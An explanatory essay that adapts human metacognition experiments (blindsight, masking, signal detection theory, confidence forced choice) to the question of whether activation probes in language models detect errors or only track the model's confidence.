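# Matching accuracy or confidence when probing language models: experimental designs taken from human metacognition research

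## Why accuracy and confidence have to be separated

Metacognition is monitoring and judging one's own thinking. Psychologists often study it by asking people to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer, then comparing the ratings with whether the answers were correct. Because people tend to be more confident when they are right, a brain signal that accompanies accuracy will tend to accompany confidence too. To find out which one the signal tracks, an experimenter needs conditions in which people are equally accurate but differ in confidence, or the reverse. Researchers who look inside large language models for signs of error or knowledge face the same problem and can use the same comparisons.

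A case from May 2026 shows how the problem comes up. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and had it write out its reasoning before the answer. While a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of a few thousand numbers, which every layer of the network updates in turn. These numbers are the model's activations. Yuan and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each written solution and trained a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property from a model's internal activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. Theirs had the form

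p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted w and b on 100 problems, marking each solution as right or wrong, and then scored 200 problems that had played no part in the fitting.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a probe that scores error, the incorrect answer should score higher instead. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. When Yuan and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.87 after right answers and 4.55 after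 wrong ones. They conclude that models "internally detect their own reasoning errors" while expressing confidence in them.

The 0.95 does not establish what the probe detects. A probe trained on right and wrong answers picks up anything in the activations that correlates with those labels, including confidence. It could be detecting errors, gauging how confident the model was, or both. We can't tell which from the probe's name, because papers name similar probes differently. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) uses the term "error detectors" for probes that predicted whether a small model's three-digit additions would be correct, with over 90% accuracy where always guessing the same way would give 50%. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also trains a probe on whether final answers are correct, but calls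 it a "confidence probe".

### How far confidence alone will carry a probe

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Output confidence is computed from those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question it can be the probability of the chosen letter, or the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ over the options, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. Verbal confidence is the confidence expressed in the model's text when it is prompted for it.

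Both the probability a model assigns to its answer and the confidence it states tend to be higher when the answer is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) put 7,227 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B, which got 75.5% of them right. The probabilities of the answer tokens predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.76, and stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the probability of the whole written solution had an AUROC of 0.68, about the same as the stated rating.

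Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that gave 75.5% confidence to each of those trivia answers would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it would never rank one answer above another. Halving all the confidence values of a well-calibrated model would make it underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) makes the same distinction for people, between how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how high it is overall.

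Good calibration is no protection against the confound. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and suppose it is perfectly calibrated at both levels:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.9) | 90 | 10 |
| Uncertain (0.6) | 60 | 40 |

The model is confident in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones. A probe that detects only whether the model was confident would therefore distinguish correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.70, counting ties as half. A researcher could report that figure as evidence of an internal error signal. But the probe gives all 100 confident answers the same score, so its AUROC among them is 0.5.

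Several recent results suggest that real probes are sometimes close to this imaginary one. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, probed code-writing models for whether a program would pass its tests. On one model the probe scored 0.842 and plain entropy 0.838; on another the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the completed text 0.703. The first comparison uses only 19 programming problems, so the ranking means little, but the closeness is suggestive. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding activations to a predictor that already had everything available from the output side raised AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another. That predictor also had the text of the questions and answers, so we can't attribute all of the overlap to confidence. For a related target, whether a model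 is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports 0.727 for a fitted entropy score and a result 0.033 higher for the probe. The interval on the difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so either could have a real advantage.

Yuan and colleagues' probe did much better than this, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.68. The gap is some evidence that the probe detects more than confidence, but it doesn't rule confidence out. The probability of a whole solution is a crude measure of confidence because it mixes the model's certainty about the answer with its certainty about every choice of wording. When they instead measured agreement among five sampled solutions, the AUROC rose to 0.82. A probe that captured the same confidence still more accurately would beat every baseline in their table without containing any further information about errors.

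A gap between activations and stated confidence is even less conclusive. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes activations that clearly indicate when a chain of reasoning is running on corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence reflects little more than whether the output looks plausible. This shows that the activations differ from what the model writes about itself, but not whether they differ from its token probabilities.

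Difficulty also confounds the comparison, because hard questions produce both errors and low confidence. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations read early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, though they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check using repeated attempts at 50 problems. On the 18 problems where the 3B model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so their probe picks up more than difficulty. However, the check doesn't control for confidence, which can also differ between attempts at the same problem.

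### Two designs on one table

Fleming and Lau start with a table that has the same four cells as the one above, counting how often people give high and low confidence to correct and incorrect judgments. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort a language model's multiple-choice answers into the same cells. They call an answer confident if its entropy is in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it is in the highest quarter, and drop the middle half.

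The confidence-matched design compares conditions or answers within a row, where confidence is equal and accuracy differs. In the example, the experimenter compares the 90 correct answers with the 10 incorrect ones, both given with 0.9 confidence, and tests whether the activations can still be used to distinguish them.

The performance-matched design compares conditions with equal task accuracy but different confidence or reported awareness. It needs two tables, one for each condition, with the same share of answers in the correct column and different shares in the confident row. Comparing confident correct answers with uncertain correct answers within a single table is not quite equivalent, for reasons given below.

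Consciousness researchers match performance across conditions because they want to study awareness, and differences in accuracy confound the comparison. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco point out in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that people usually do a task better when they are aware of the stimulus, so a contrast between aware and unaware trials may pick up the brain activity behind perceiving well. A probe for detecting errors is instead meant to track accuracy, so confidence is the confound.

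### How accuracy can stay fixed while confidence moves

Two conditions can agree in accuracy and differ in confidence even if accuracy and confidence come from the same evidence. Signal detection theory, the standard account in psychology of decisions made under noise, explains how. For example, an observer might have to say whether a striped patch tilts left or right. Each presentation produces evidence, negative for left and positive for right, and noise makes its amount vary between presentations. The observer answers "right" when the evidence is above zero. For confidence, the observer applies a further criterion, the amount of evidence required before saying "confident".

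In an example from Morales and colleagues, an observer judges whether patches tilt left or right. In condition A, left-tilted patches produce evidence averaging −1 and right-tilted ones +1, with a standard deviation of 1. In condition B, the averages are −2 and +2 and the standard deviation is 2. The observer says "confident" in both conditions whenever the evidence is below −2 or above +2. d′ (d-prime) measures how well the observer tells the two tilts apart, independent of any preference for one response. It is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 2 in both conditions. Under the usual bell-shaped noise, the observer is right about 84% of the time in each condition, but is confident on about 16% of trials in A and 52% in B. This is because accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise, while confidence here depends on how far the evidence is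 from zero. The difference in confidence also depends on the observer keeping the same criterion, since moving it from 2 to 4 in condition B would make the observer confident as often there as in A.

The same two quantities describe a language model's judgments. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It answered yes for 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Their analysis gives a d′ of 1.67, so the model distinguishes right from wrong answers fairly well. Its criterion is −1.34, where zero would mean no bias toward yes or no, so it needs very little evidence to answer yes. The 68% figure alone would make the model look nearly unable to detect its mistakes.

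Unlike a human observer, a language model set to give its most probable answer repeats that answer whenever it gets the same prompt. There is no noise from trial to trial, so the spread in its evidence has to come from differences between questions. A condition for a language model is usually a set of questions or a way of wording the prompt.

### Matching conditions and matching answers

Experimenters can match whole conditions, so that the model is right 75% of the time in both, or single answers, so that both are correct or both have a confidence of 0.7. The two procedures control different things. Each answer has its own output confidence, but whether one answer is right or wrong is only weak evidence of performance capacity, which is how well a person or model can do the task in a condition.

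Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of four-option questions because it knows a fifth of the answers and guesses at the rest. Half of its correct answers are then lucky guesses. If we compare its correct answers with those from a set where it scores 95%, every answer in the comparison is right, but the model's ability on the two sets is very different. Morales and colleagues call this "artificial" matching and advise against it. For the same reason, comparing only correct answers is not a performance-matched design.

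When two conditions are matched only on average confidence, confidence can still vary from answer to answer, and a probe can pick up that variation. For example, two conditions both average 0.7 if every answer in one has a confidence of 0.7, while the other has half its answers at 0.95 and half at 0.45. Matching confidence answer by answer is therefore a tighter control.

If a model were calibrated in every condition, its average confidence would equal its accuracy in each, so two conditions could not have the same accuracy but different confidence, or the reverse. Any experiment that matches conditions on one and compares them on the other therefore depends on finding or creating some miscalibration. Matching individual answers on confidence doesn't require miscalibration. The perfectly calibrated model in the table, for example, has 10 wrong answers at 0.9 confidence that can be compared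 with its 90 right answers at the same confidence.

Matched groups let an experimenter test whether an internal signal follows confidence when accuracy is fixed, and whether it follows accuracy when confidence is fixed. If a probe reads only confidence, its output will shift between conditions matched for accuracy but not confidence, and it will separate right from wrong answers no better than chance when confidence is equal. A probe that does better than chance among answers of equal confidence is reading something that the chosen measure of confidence leaves out.

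Yuan and colleagues came closest to addressing the second question when they counted the wrong solutions that had both a stated confidence of 4 or 5 and a probe score above 0.5. These were 65% of all wrong solutions. But the confidence ratings cluster at the top of the scale, with averages of 4.87 and 4.55, so selecting the high ones barely controls for confidence. The model's output confidence could still differ between the right and wrong solutions that remained.

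## Human experiments that equate accuracy while confidence or awareness differs

The performance-matched design in human research draws heavily on studies of blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet they do better than chance when forced to choose between two possible stimuli there. Some choose correctly more than 80% of the time while believing that they are guessing, according to research excerpted in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006).

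An effect like blindsight is harder to show in people with healthy eyesight, because an observer who claims to have seen nothing may have had a faint impression and not reported it (Samaha, Barrett and colleagues, 2016, *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*). Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, avoided this problem by looking for a smaller effect, which they named relative blindsight. The same people would do a task equally well in two conditions but report seeing the stimulus more often in one of them. Nobody has to be completely unaware of the stimulus, and a participant who is generally reluctant to say "seen" will be reluctant in both conditions.

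### A masked shape at two delays

On each trial, a white square or diamond appeared briefly on a black screen. A mask followed, a larger figure whose inner edge ran along the target's outline. The participant said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or guessed.

The mask makes the shape harder to identify, by an amount that depends on the delay between the start of the target and the start of the mask. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, describe the relationship as U-shaped, since people identify the target easily when the delay is very short or very long and do worst in between. Two different delays, one on each side of the U, can therefore produce the same accuracy. Lau and Passingham measured both responses over a range of delays and chose 33 and 100 milliseconds. Accuracy was about the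 same at these two delays, but people were more likely to say they had guessed when the delay was 33 milliseconds.

Jannati and Di Lollo replicated the effect using the same procedure with 30 students, comparing delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds. Accuracy did not differ reliably (t(29) = 0.58, p = 0.57), but students said "seen" less often at the shorter delay (t(29) = 3.05, p < 0.005). The t statistic is the average difference between two conditions divided by its standard error, so chance alone usually produces a value near zero. Morales and colleagues cite another replication by Maniscalco and Lau (2016), who also compared several models of the data. In the best models, a first stage of processing determines accuracy, and a later stage evaluates the first and determines awareness.

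Lau and Passingham then used functional MRI to compare brain activity at the two delays. Activity was higher at the long delay in only one area, the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (area 46), near the front of the brain. Activity in the parietal cortex, further back, did not differ significantly even at lenient statistical thresholds. When they pooled the two delays and compared correct trials with incorrect ones, they found differences in ventral prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal areas. According to Bownds's extracts, that pattern resembled the network earlier studies had linked to visual consciousness. Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the earlier parietal findings reflected how well people did the task.

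If a probe detects errors, its output should stay the same across the matched conditions, as parietal activity did. If it tracks confidence instead, its output should differ between them, as activity in area 46 did.

The parietal result is less certain than the prefrontal one, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Morales and colleagues describe a study of a blindsight patient in which the experimenters adjusted the stimuli until he did equally well in his sighted and blind fields. Frontal and parietal areas were both more active for stimuli in the sighted field.

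### Raising signal and noise together

Lau and Passingham found their matched conditions by trying many delays. Later researchers designed such conditions deliberately, using a bias in how people form confidence. Morales and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's confidence depended heavily on positive evidence (the evidence for the chosen answer) and only a little on the evidence against it. Some artificial neural networks share this bias. Accuracy, however, still depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so raising both in proportion should increase confidence and leave accuracy unchanged.

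Suppose an observer has two evidence counters, one for "left" and one for "right", and chooses whichever is higher. The counter for the correct answer averages 2, the other averages 1, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between them then averages 1 with a standard deviation of √2, so the observer is right with probability

Φ((2 − 1) / √2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

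where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Now double everything, so that the counters average 4 and 2 and the noise is 2:

Φ((4 − 2) / (2√2)) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76

The observer is right 76% of the time in both conditions, but the winning counter averages 2.20 in the first and 4.40 in the second. If confidence depends only on the winning counter, it is therefore twice as high on average in the second condition. If the observer says "confident" whenever the winning counter is above 3, the share of confident answers rises from 18% to 79%.

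This does not yet show that people ignore the evidence against their choice. Doubling everything also doubles the gap between the counters, so someone whose confidence followed the gap would become more confident too. To separate the two rules, the experimenter can raise both counters by the same amount and leave the noise alone, as in the last row here:

| Counter averages | Noise | Accuracy | Average winning counter | Average gap | Winner above 3 |
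|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 76% | 2.20 | 1.40 | 18% |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 76% | 4.40 | 2.80 | 79% |
| 4 and 3 | 1 | 76% | 4.20 | 1.40 | 92% |

Only an observer who discounts the losing counter becomes more confident when the averages go from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3.

Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau used both methods in 2015, as Morales and colleagues describe. In some experiments they laid a striped pattern over a fainter one tilted the opposite way and asked people which way the stronger pattern tilted. Raising the contrast of both patterns made people more confident at similar accuracy. In other experiments they showed moving dots and increased the number of dots while keeping the same fraction moving together. This raised signal and noise in proportion, and confidence went up again.

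Each method has its own confound. Raising both signal and noise makes the whole stimulus stronger in the high-confidence condition. With opposing patterns, the experimenter can lower the noise to keep the overall strength equal, but the patterns push the observer toward conflicting responses.

An observer who knew the averages and the noise in every condition would not be more confident in any of them. For these counters, the log odds that the chosen answer is right are the difference between the two averages, times the gap on that trial, divided by the square of the noise. This equals the gap in the first and third rows and half the gap in the second, where gaps are twice as large, so the log odds have the same distribution in all three. The extra confidence comes from applying one rule to conditions that need different rules, which is a form of miscalibration. Morales and colleagues recommend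 mixing the conditions at random, because people find it hard to adjust their criteria from one trial to the next.

### Samaha and colleagues' test of the method

Samaha and colleagues tried the proportional method on 15 people. A striped patch tilted 45 degrees left or right appeared in random black and white noise for 33 milliseconds. Participants reported the tilt and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The high-evidence condition used a stripe contrast that an adaptive procedure had already set for each person, aiming for about 79% correct. The low-evidence condition halved the contrast of both the stripes and the noise. Each person did 320 trials, with the two conditions in random order.

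Confidence was higher in the high-evidence condition (t(14) = 3.07, p = 0.008), and d′ did not differ reliably (t(14) = 0.95, p = 0.36). Since too little data can also produce a non-significant result, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It was 0.11, meaning the data were about nine times more probable if the manipulation had no effect on d′ than if it had an effect of roughly the size they specified in advance.

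They took that size from Koizumi and colleagues, who had found an effect of positive evidence on d′ in a difficult version of their task. The Bayes factor is therefore good evidence against an effect that large but weaker evidence against a smaller one. That earlier effect also means that the method does not guarantee equal accuracy, so researchers have to check accuracy each time.

People answered faster in the high-evidence condition (877 milliseconds on average) than in the low-evidence one (908 milliseconds), and this difference (t(14) = 7.24) was more reliable than the difference in confidence. Samaha and colleagues connect it to the old observation that people respond faster when they are more certain. But the stronger stimulus might also have been easier to process in some way that d′ doesn't capture.

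After separating confidence from accuracy, they tested whether the extra confidence helps people remember what they saw. Some theories of consciousness hold that information must be conscious to enter working memory. Participants saw one or three of the same patches, waited seven seconds, and then judged whether a clearly visible patch had the same tilt as the earlier patch in the same location. With one patch, d′ was 1.32 for high-evidence stimuli and 1.33 for low-evidence ones, with a Bayes factor of 0.10. With three patches, the Bayes factor was 0.48, which is close to uninformative.

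This is decent evidence that the manipulation did not improve memory for a single patch, but weaker evidence about awareness, because confidence did not differ reliably in the memory task (average ratings for one patch were 2.67 and 2.62). Participants were rating their memory judgments, so they could still have seen the high-evidence patches more clearly at the start, but Samaha and colleagues have to assume this from the earlier task.

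Koizumi and colleagues similarly found that higher confidence brought no benefit on two tests of cognitive control. Morales and colleagues warn against reading too much into that result, because the average ratings being compared were about 2 and 2.3 at one level of accuracy, and 2.3 and 2.5 at another, on a four-point scale. Confidence might matter only below or above that range. The same caution applies to a probe whose output stays the same when a model's confidence changes slightly, since a larger change might have affected the output.

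Whether accuracy is matched can also depend on how the researchers measure it. Little and Clifford (2025), in *Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception*, had 33 people turn a bar to match the tilt of a briefly shown patch, which gives an error in degrees and not just a right or wrong answer. Average confidence was 3.10 with high positive evidence and 2.92 with low (t(32) = 6.87), and the evidence on accuracy was mixed:

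- The median error was 8.65 degrees with high evidence and 8.42 with low, and the Bayes factor of 0.27 favors no difference.
- The mean error was 10.81 degrees with high evidence and 11.30 with low. The Bayes factor was 0.76, which doesn't settle the matter.
- The estimated rate of pure guesses was lower with high evidence, with a Bayes factor of 6.74 in favor of a difference. The statistical model behind this estimate fitted one condition better than the other, so the estimate is uncertain.

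Participants whose confidence rose most also tended to have the largest drops in mean error. If Little and Clifford had looked only at the median error, accuracy would have seemed well matched.

### Different cues at the two delays

Jannati and Di Lollo accept that people say "seen" less often at the shorter delay in Lau and Passingham's experiment, but they think people do a different task at each delay. When two brief images follow each other within about 40 milliseconds, the visual system tends to merge them. At 33 milliseconds, the white target and the white mask look like a single white figure, except for four small black triangles where the background shows through. The viewer can work out the target's shape from the position of the triangles without seeing its outline. At 100 milliseconds, the target appears separately and the viewer sees its outline.

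People could do equally well with either cue and still be less willing to say they "saw" a shape they had inferred from four triangles. Jannati and Di Lollo call this part of their account speculative. They tested it with a target for which merging would provide no new cue. The target had two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and the mask added more columns on either side. The 22 participants said whether the missing dot was on the left or the right.

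Accuracy at a delay of 28 milliseconds matched accuracy at 250 milliseconds, and accuracy at 56 milliseconds matched accuracy at 112 milliseconds. The rate of "seen" responses was also about the same within each pair (for the first pair, t(21) = 0.52, p > 0.61).

That supports their account but doesn't prove it. Failing to find a difference among 22 people is not strong evidence that none exists, and they changed the target, the question and the delays along with the cue. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original effect came from the triangles. Still, we can no longer safely assume that only awareness differed between Lau and Passingham's delays. Lau and Passingham reported that differences in stimulus timing did not drive the prefrontal activity, but that doesn't address which part of the image people were using.

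A better defense comes from experiments in which the cue stays the same. Samaha and colleagues' participants judged the tilt of stripes in both conditions, and their confidence still changed without a reliable change in d′. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the prefrontal area that Lau and Passingham had identified. At a single delay of 100 milliseconds, the stimulation reduced awareness without affecting accuracy. Jannati and Di Lollo agree that their objection about cues doesn't apply there, but point out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is also involved in perceptual decisions, so both the stimulation result and the original imaging result could reflect decision-making rather than awareness.

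A language model could likewise reach the same accuracy by different methods under two wordings of a prompt, perhaps recalling the answer under one and eliminating options under the other. A difference in its activations between the two wordings could then reflect the method rather than its confidence.

### Changes in what people are willing to report

In a third experiment, Jannati and Di Lollo kept the dots but changed a few words of the instructions. Eleven new participants pressed one button if they "think" they saw the target, whereas earlier participants had pressed it if they "actually saw" the target. The new participants reported seeing it considerably more often (F(1, 31) = 5.74, p = 0.02), while accuracy stayed about the same.

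Different instructions can produce equal accuracy but different reported awareness, presumably without changing what anyone sees. In signal detection terms, the new wording lowered the criterion for saying "seen". Reports of "seen" increased most at intermediate delays, so a change of criterion can create or hide a difference between delays as well as raise reports overall.

Balsdon and Azzopardi made this objection in *Absolute and relative blindsight* (2015). They repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment and found that relative blindsight disappeared when they used measures free of response bias. If that result holds generally, the original participants may have been more willing to say "seen" at some delays than at others without seeing any more clearly.

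Researchers have also used bias-free measures to test the stronger claim that healthy people can identify things they are entirely unaware of (blindsight). In Peters and Lau's task, a striped patch appears in only one of two intervals. The participant guesses the tilt in both, then bets on the guess more likely to be right. Even someone reluctant to say "seen" should bet on the interval with the patch if they are at all aware of it. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020) say in *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* that earlier results with a bias-free task suggest that apparent blindsight in healthy observers may come from response bias. This leaves open whether the degree of awareness can differ when accuracy is equal.

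Removing the criterion in this way can leave a measure of correct choices only, which may no longer capture the subjective side that the researchers set out to study. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) observe in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* that betting on one of two intervals seems equivalent to an ordinary test of whether people can tell which interval had the patch.

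The main defense against the criterion objection is to mix the conditions at random, so that participants can't easily adopt a separate criterion for each. Jannati and Di Lollo did this in their replication of the two-delay experiment, and the difference in "seen" reports remained. But a merged image looks different from two separate ones, so participants might still have treated the two kinds of trial differently.

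A change of criterion ruins the comparison for a researcher studying consciousness, because awareness itself hasn't changed. It can still be useful for someone testing a probe, because stated confidence then differs at equal accuracy, and the researcher can check whether the probe tracks it. This does not test whether the probe tracks the model's output confidence, which might not have changed.

### Sorting trials by the report

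Fahrenfort and colleagues identify another problem with sorting individual trials into "seen" and "unseen" and comparing the brain activity in each group. Suppose the internal signal on trials with a target averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the observer says "seen" above 1.5, the signal averages 2.51 on seen trials and 0.86 on unseen ones. If the observer becomes more cautious and says "seen" only above 2.5, the averages rise to 3.14 and 1.49. Both averages rise even though the signals are the same, because trials between 1.5 and 2.5 move from the seen group, where they were the weakest, to the unseen group, where they are the strongest.

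Two experiments tested this with EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Participants watched a rapid stream of textures and looked for a square. The experimenters penalized them either for reporting a square that wasn't there, to make them cautious, or for missing one, to make them liberal. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the criterion moved from −0.30 under the liberal scheme to 0.73 under the cautious one, while d′ changed much less, from 2.12 to 2.39.

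The second experiment, with 26 people, used a four-point scale of visual experience, from none to clear. Participants were told to answer only according to what they experienced, whatever the feedback. Their criterion still moved from −0.59 to 0.60, despite these instructions and the more detailed scale.

Fahrenfort and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell from the EEG whether a square had appeared. When they sorted the trials by report (seen or unseen), the classifier did better under the cautious criterion (F(1, 40) = 20.98, p < 0.0001). Without sorting, its performance did not differ reliably between the two criteria (F(1, 40) = 1.16, p = 0.29). This is strong evidence that the sorting was responsible, because they used the same classifiers in both analyses, and the sorted analysis matched the number of seen trials across the two criteria and did the same for unseen trials.

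This criticism mostly does not apply to Lau and Passingham's main imaging result, because they compared all the trials at one delay with all the trials at the other without sorting them by "seen" and "guessed". The criterion could still explain why reports differed between delays, but it would not affect which trials entered the brain comparison. With language models, the problem arises when researchers compare "confident" answers from two conditions and the cutoff means something different in each. The average activations in both the confident and the uncertain groups can then differ between conditions even if the model processes the questions in the same way.

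### What matching performance controls for

Of the many possible confounds, accuracy is especially important to match because experimenters could otherwise mistake the brain activity behind good perception for awareness. Morales and colleagues also give a practical reason. Experimenters can measure accuracy directly but have no simple measure of effort or working memory load. If people do equally well in two conditions, those other demands are more likely to be similar too.

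Matching accuracy makes it more likely, but not certain, that a remaining difference in brain activity reflects confidence or awareness, because the experiment measures performance on only one of the many tasks a participant could do with the same stimulus. Two patches might be equally easy to classify as left or right but not equally easy to detect on a blank screen. Morales and colleagues show that this follows from signal detection theory, since raising the average internal responses and their noise together can leave d′ for tilt unchanged while making both left- and right-tilted patches easier to tell from a blank screen. A brain area that is more active in the confident condition might therefore be responding to how detectable the patch is.

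Some theories of consciousness also predict that matching performance will remove part of the difference in awareness that researchers want to study. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious by entering a system that makes it available throughout the brain, which improves how the brain processes it. If awareness improves performance, equating performance removes the differences in awareness that affect the task and leaves only those that don't. Morales and colleagues accept this limitation. A matched experiment can show that awareness can differ when performance doesn't, but not that awareness never improves performance.

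Tests of an error probe have a similar limit. If the internal process that makes a model confident also helps it answer correctly, comparing conditions matched for accuracy will show only the part of confidence that doesn't affect the answers.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of awareness. In most of them, people reported intermediate awareness in both conditions, so the results concern how clearly people perceived a stimulus rather than whether they perceived it consciously. An ideal experiment would match performance between a condition with no awareness and one with some, but it has been hard to show convincingly that healthy people can perform above chance without awareness.

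Finally, whatever causes the difference in awareness is itself a confound. With masking, it can be a few tens of milliseconds of delay. With the proportional method, it is the strength of the whole stimulus, a much bigger physical difference. Morales and colleagues propose combining experiments whose confounds don't overlap. One experiment might present the same faint stimulus every time and compare the trials on which people saw it with those on which they didn't, even though accuracy will differ. Another might match accuracy but let the stimulus differ. Brain activity that accompanies awareness in both is hard to attribute to either accuracy or the stimulus, since each was constant in one of the experiments.

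## Human experiments that equate confidence while accuracy differs

A confidence-matched experiment needs two conditions in which people are equally confident. The simplest way to find them is to collect confidence ratings and look for conditions with matching averages. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) describes two such cases from research on attention. In 2008, Wilimzig and colleagues cued people toward the striped patch they would probably have to judge. People judged cued patches more accurately than uncued ones, but their confidence did not change. In 2019, Recht and colleagues had people look for targets in a rapid series. People identified a second target much more accurately when it came straight after the first than when it came two or three places later, but they were about equally confident. Two other studies, however, found that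 attention raised confidence more than accuracy.

Equal ratings can also hide unequal confidence. People differ in what they mean by a 3 out of 4, and one person's meaning can change between conditions. Rahnev discusses criterion attraction, which occurs when an experimenter mixes trials from two tasks that call for different confidence criteria. People move the two criteria toward each other, so their ratings fall on one task and rise on the other while their accuracy stays the same. Two conditions could therefore get similar ratings partly because the experimenter mixed them.

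### Choosing between two decisions

In confidence forced choice, a person makes a decision about one stimulus, then about another, and then says which decision deserves more confidence, instead of rating their confidence in each on a scale. *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2022) sets out the procedure and a mathematical model of it.

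To equate confidence between two conditions, the experimenter takes one stimulus from each and varies how hard they are. Suppose someone does tasks A and B with these results:

| Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% | 75% | 35% |
| 85% | 75% | 50% |
| 92% | 75% | 65% |

When the person is equally accurate on both tasks, they are usually more confident in B. They choose the two tasks equally often only when they get 85% right on A and 75% right on B, which is the point of equal confidence. The person is underconfident on A relative to B, because they need higher accuracy on A to be equally confident.

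Researchers usually convert each accuracy to a z-score with the inverse of Φ, the normal curve from the previous section. Here 85% becomes 1.036 and 75% becomes 0.674, a gap of 0.362. They then fit a curve to all the choices:

P(choose A) = Φ((Δ − PEC) / s)

where Δ is the z-score for A minus the z-score for B, s is how gradually the choices shift as Δ grows, and PEC is the gap at the point of equal confidence. A PEC of zero means no bias toward either task.

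### Two studies of peripheral vision with opposite results

People see less detail at the edge of their vision than at the center, and researchers have used forced choice to test whether confidence reflects this. In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021) had 15 students judge whether striped patches were tilted 5 degrees clockwise or counterclockwise. On each trial, one patch appeared where the student was looking and another 30 degrees to the right, in random order and for 80 milliseconds each. The student then chose which of their two judgments was more likely to be right.

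Each student did this 500 times. The experimenters kept changing the contrast of the patches so that accuracy would range from chance to about 95%, and used each student's answers to estimate their accuracy at any given contrast. Students had to be much more accurate in the periphery to be equally confident there (the point of equal confidence, peripheral minus central, averaged 2.01; t(14) = 8.81). When accuracy was equal, they tended to be more confident in the central judgment.

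If we convert the z-scores directly back to percentages, someone who was 60% correct in the center would need to be about 99% correct in the periphery. Estimates this close to perfect accuracy are imprecise, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

The students might have judged by how the patches looked rather than how well they were doing. Peripheral patches needed higher contrast, but anyone who took high contrast as a sign of accuracy would have been overconfident in the periphery. Students might also have known that a patch of the same size is harder to judge in the periphery. Toscani and colleagues tested this with 10 students by enlarging the peripheral patch and shrinking the central one until the central patch needed more contrast. The point of equal confidence was still 2.16 (t(9) = 2.51).

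Two of the same researchers later helped run a similar experiment with a task that suits peripheral vision. In *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025) showed 12 people photographs in pairs, each photograph for 50 milliseconds, and asked whether the scene was a desert, beach, mountain or forest. One photograph in each pair was visible only through a central window, and the other had its center grayed out, leaving an outer ring. Over 420 trials, the experimenters varied the difficulty by changing the sizes of the window and the gray area.

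This time the average point of equal confidence was −0.915 (95% interval −1.578 to −0.253). Someone who got 50% right from the ring would need to get about 82% right from the window to be equally confident, so people were overconfident in the periphery relative to the center.

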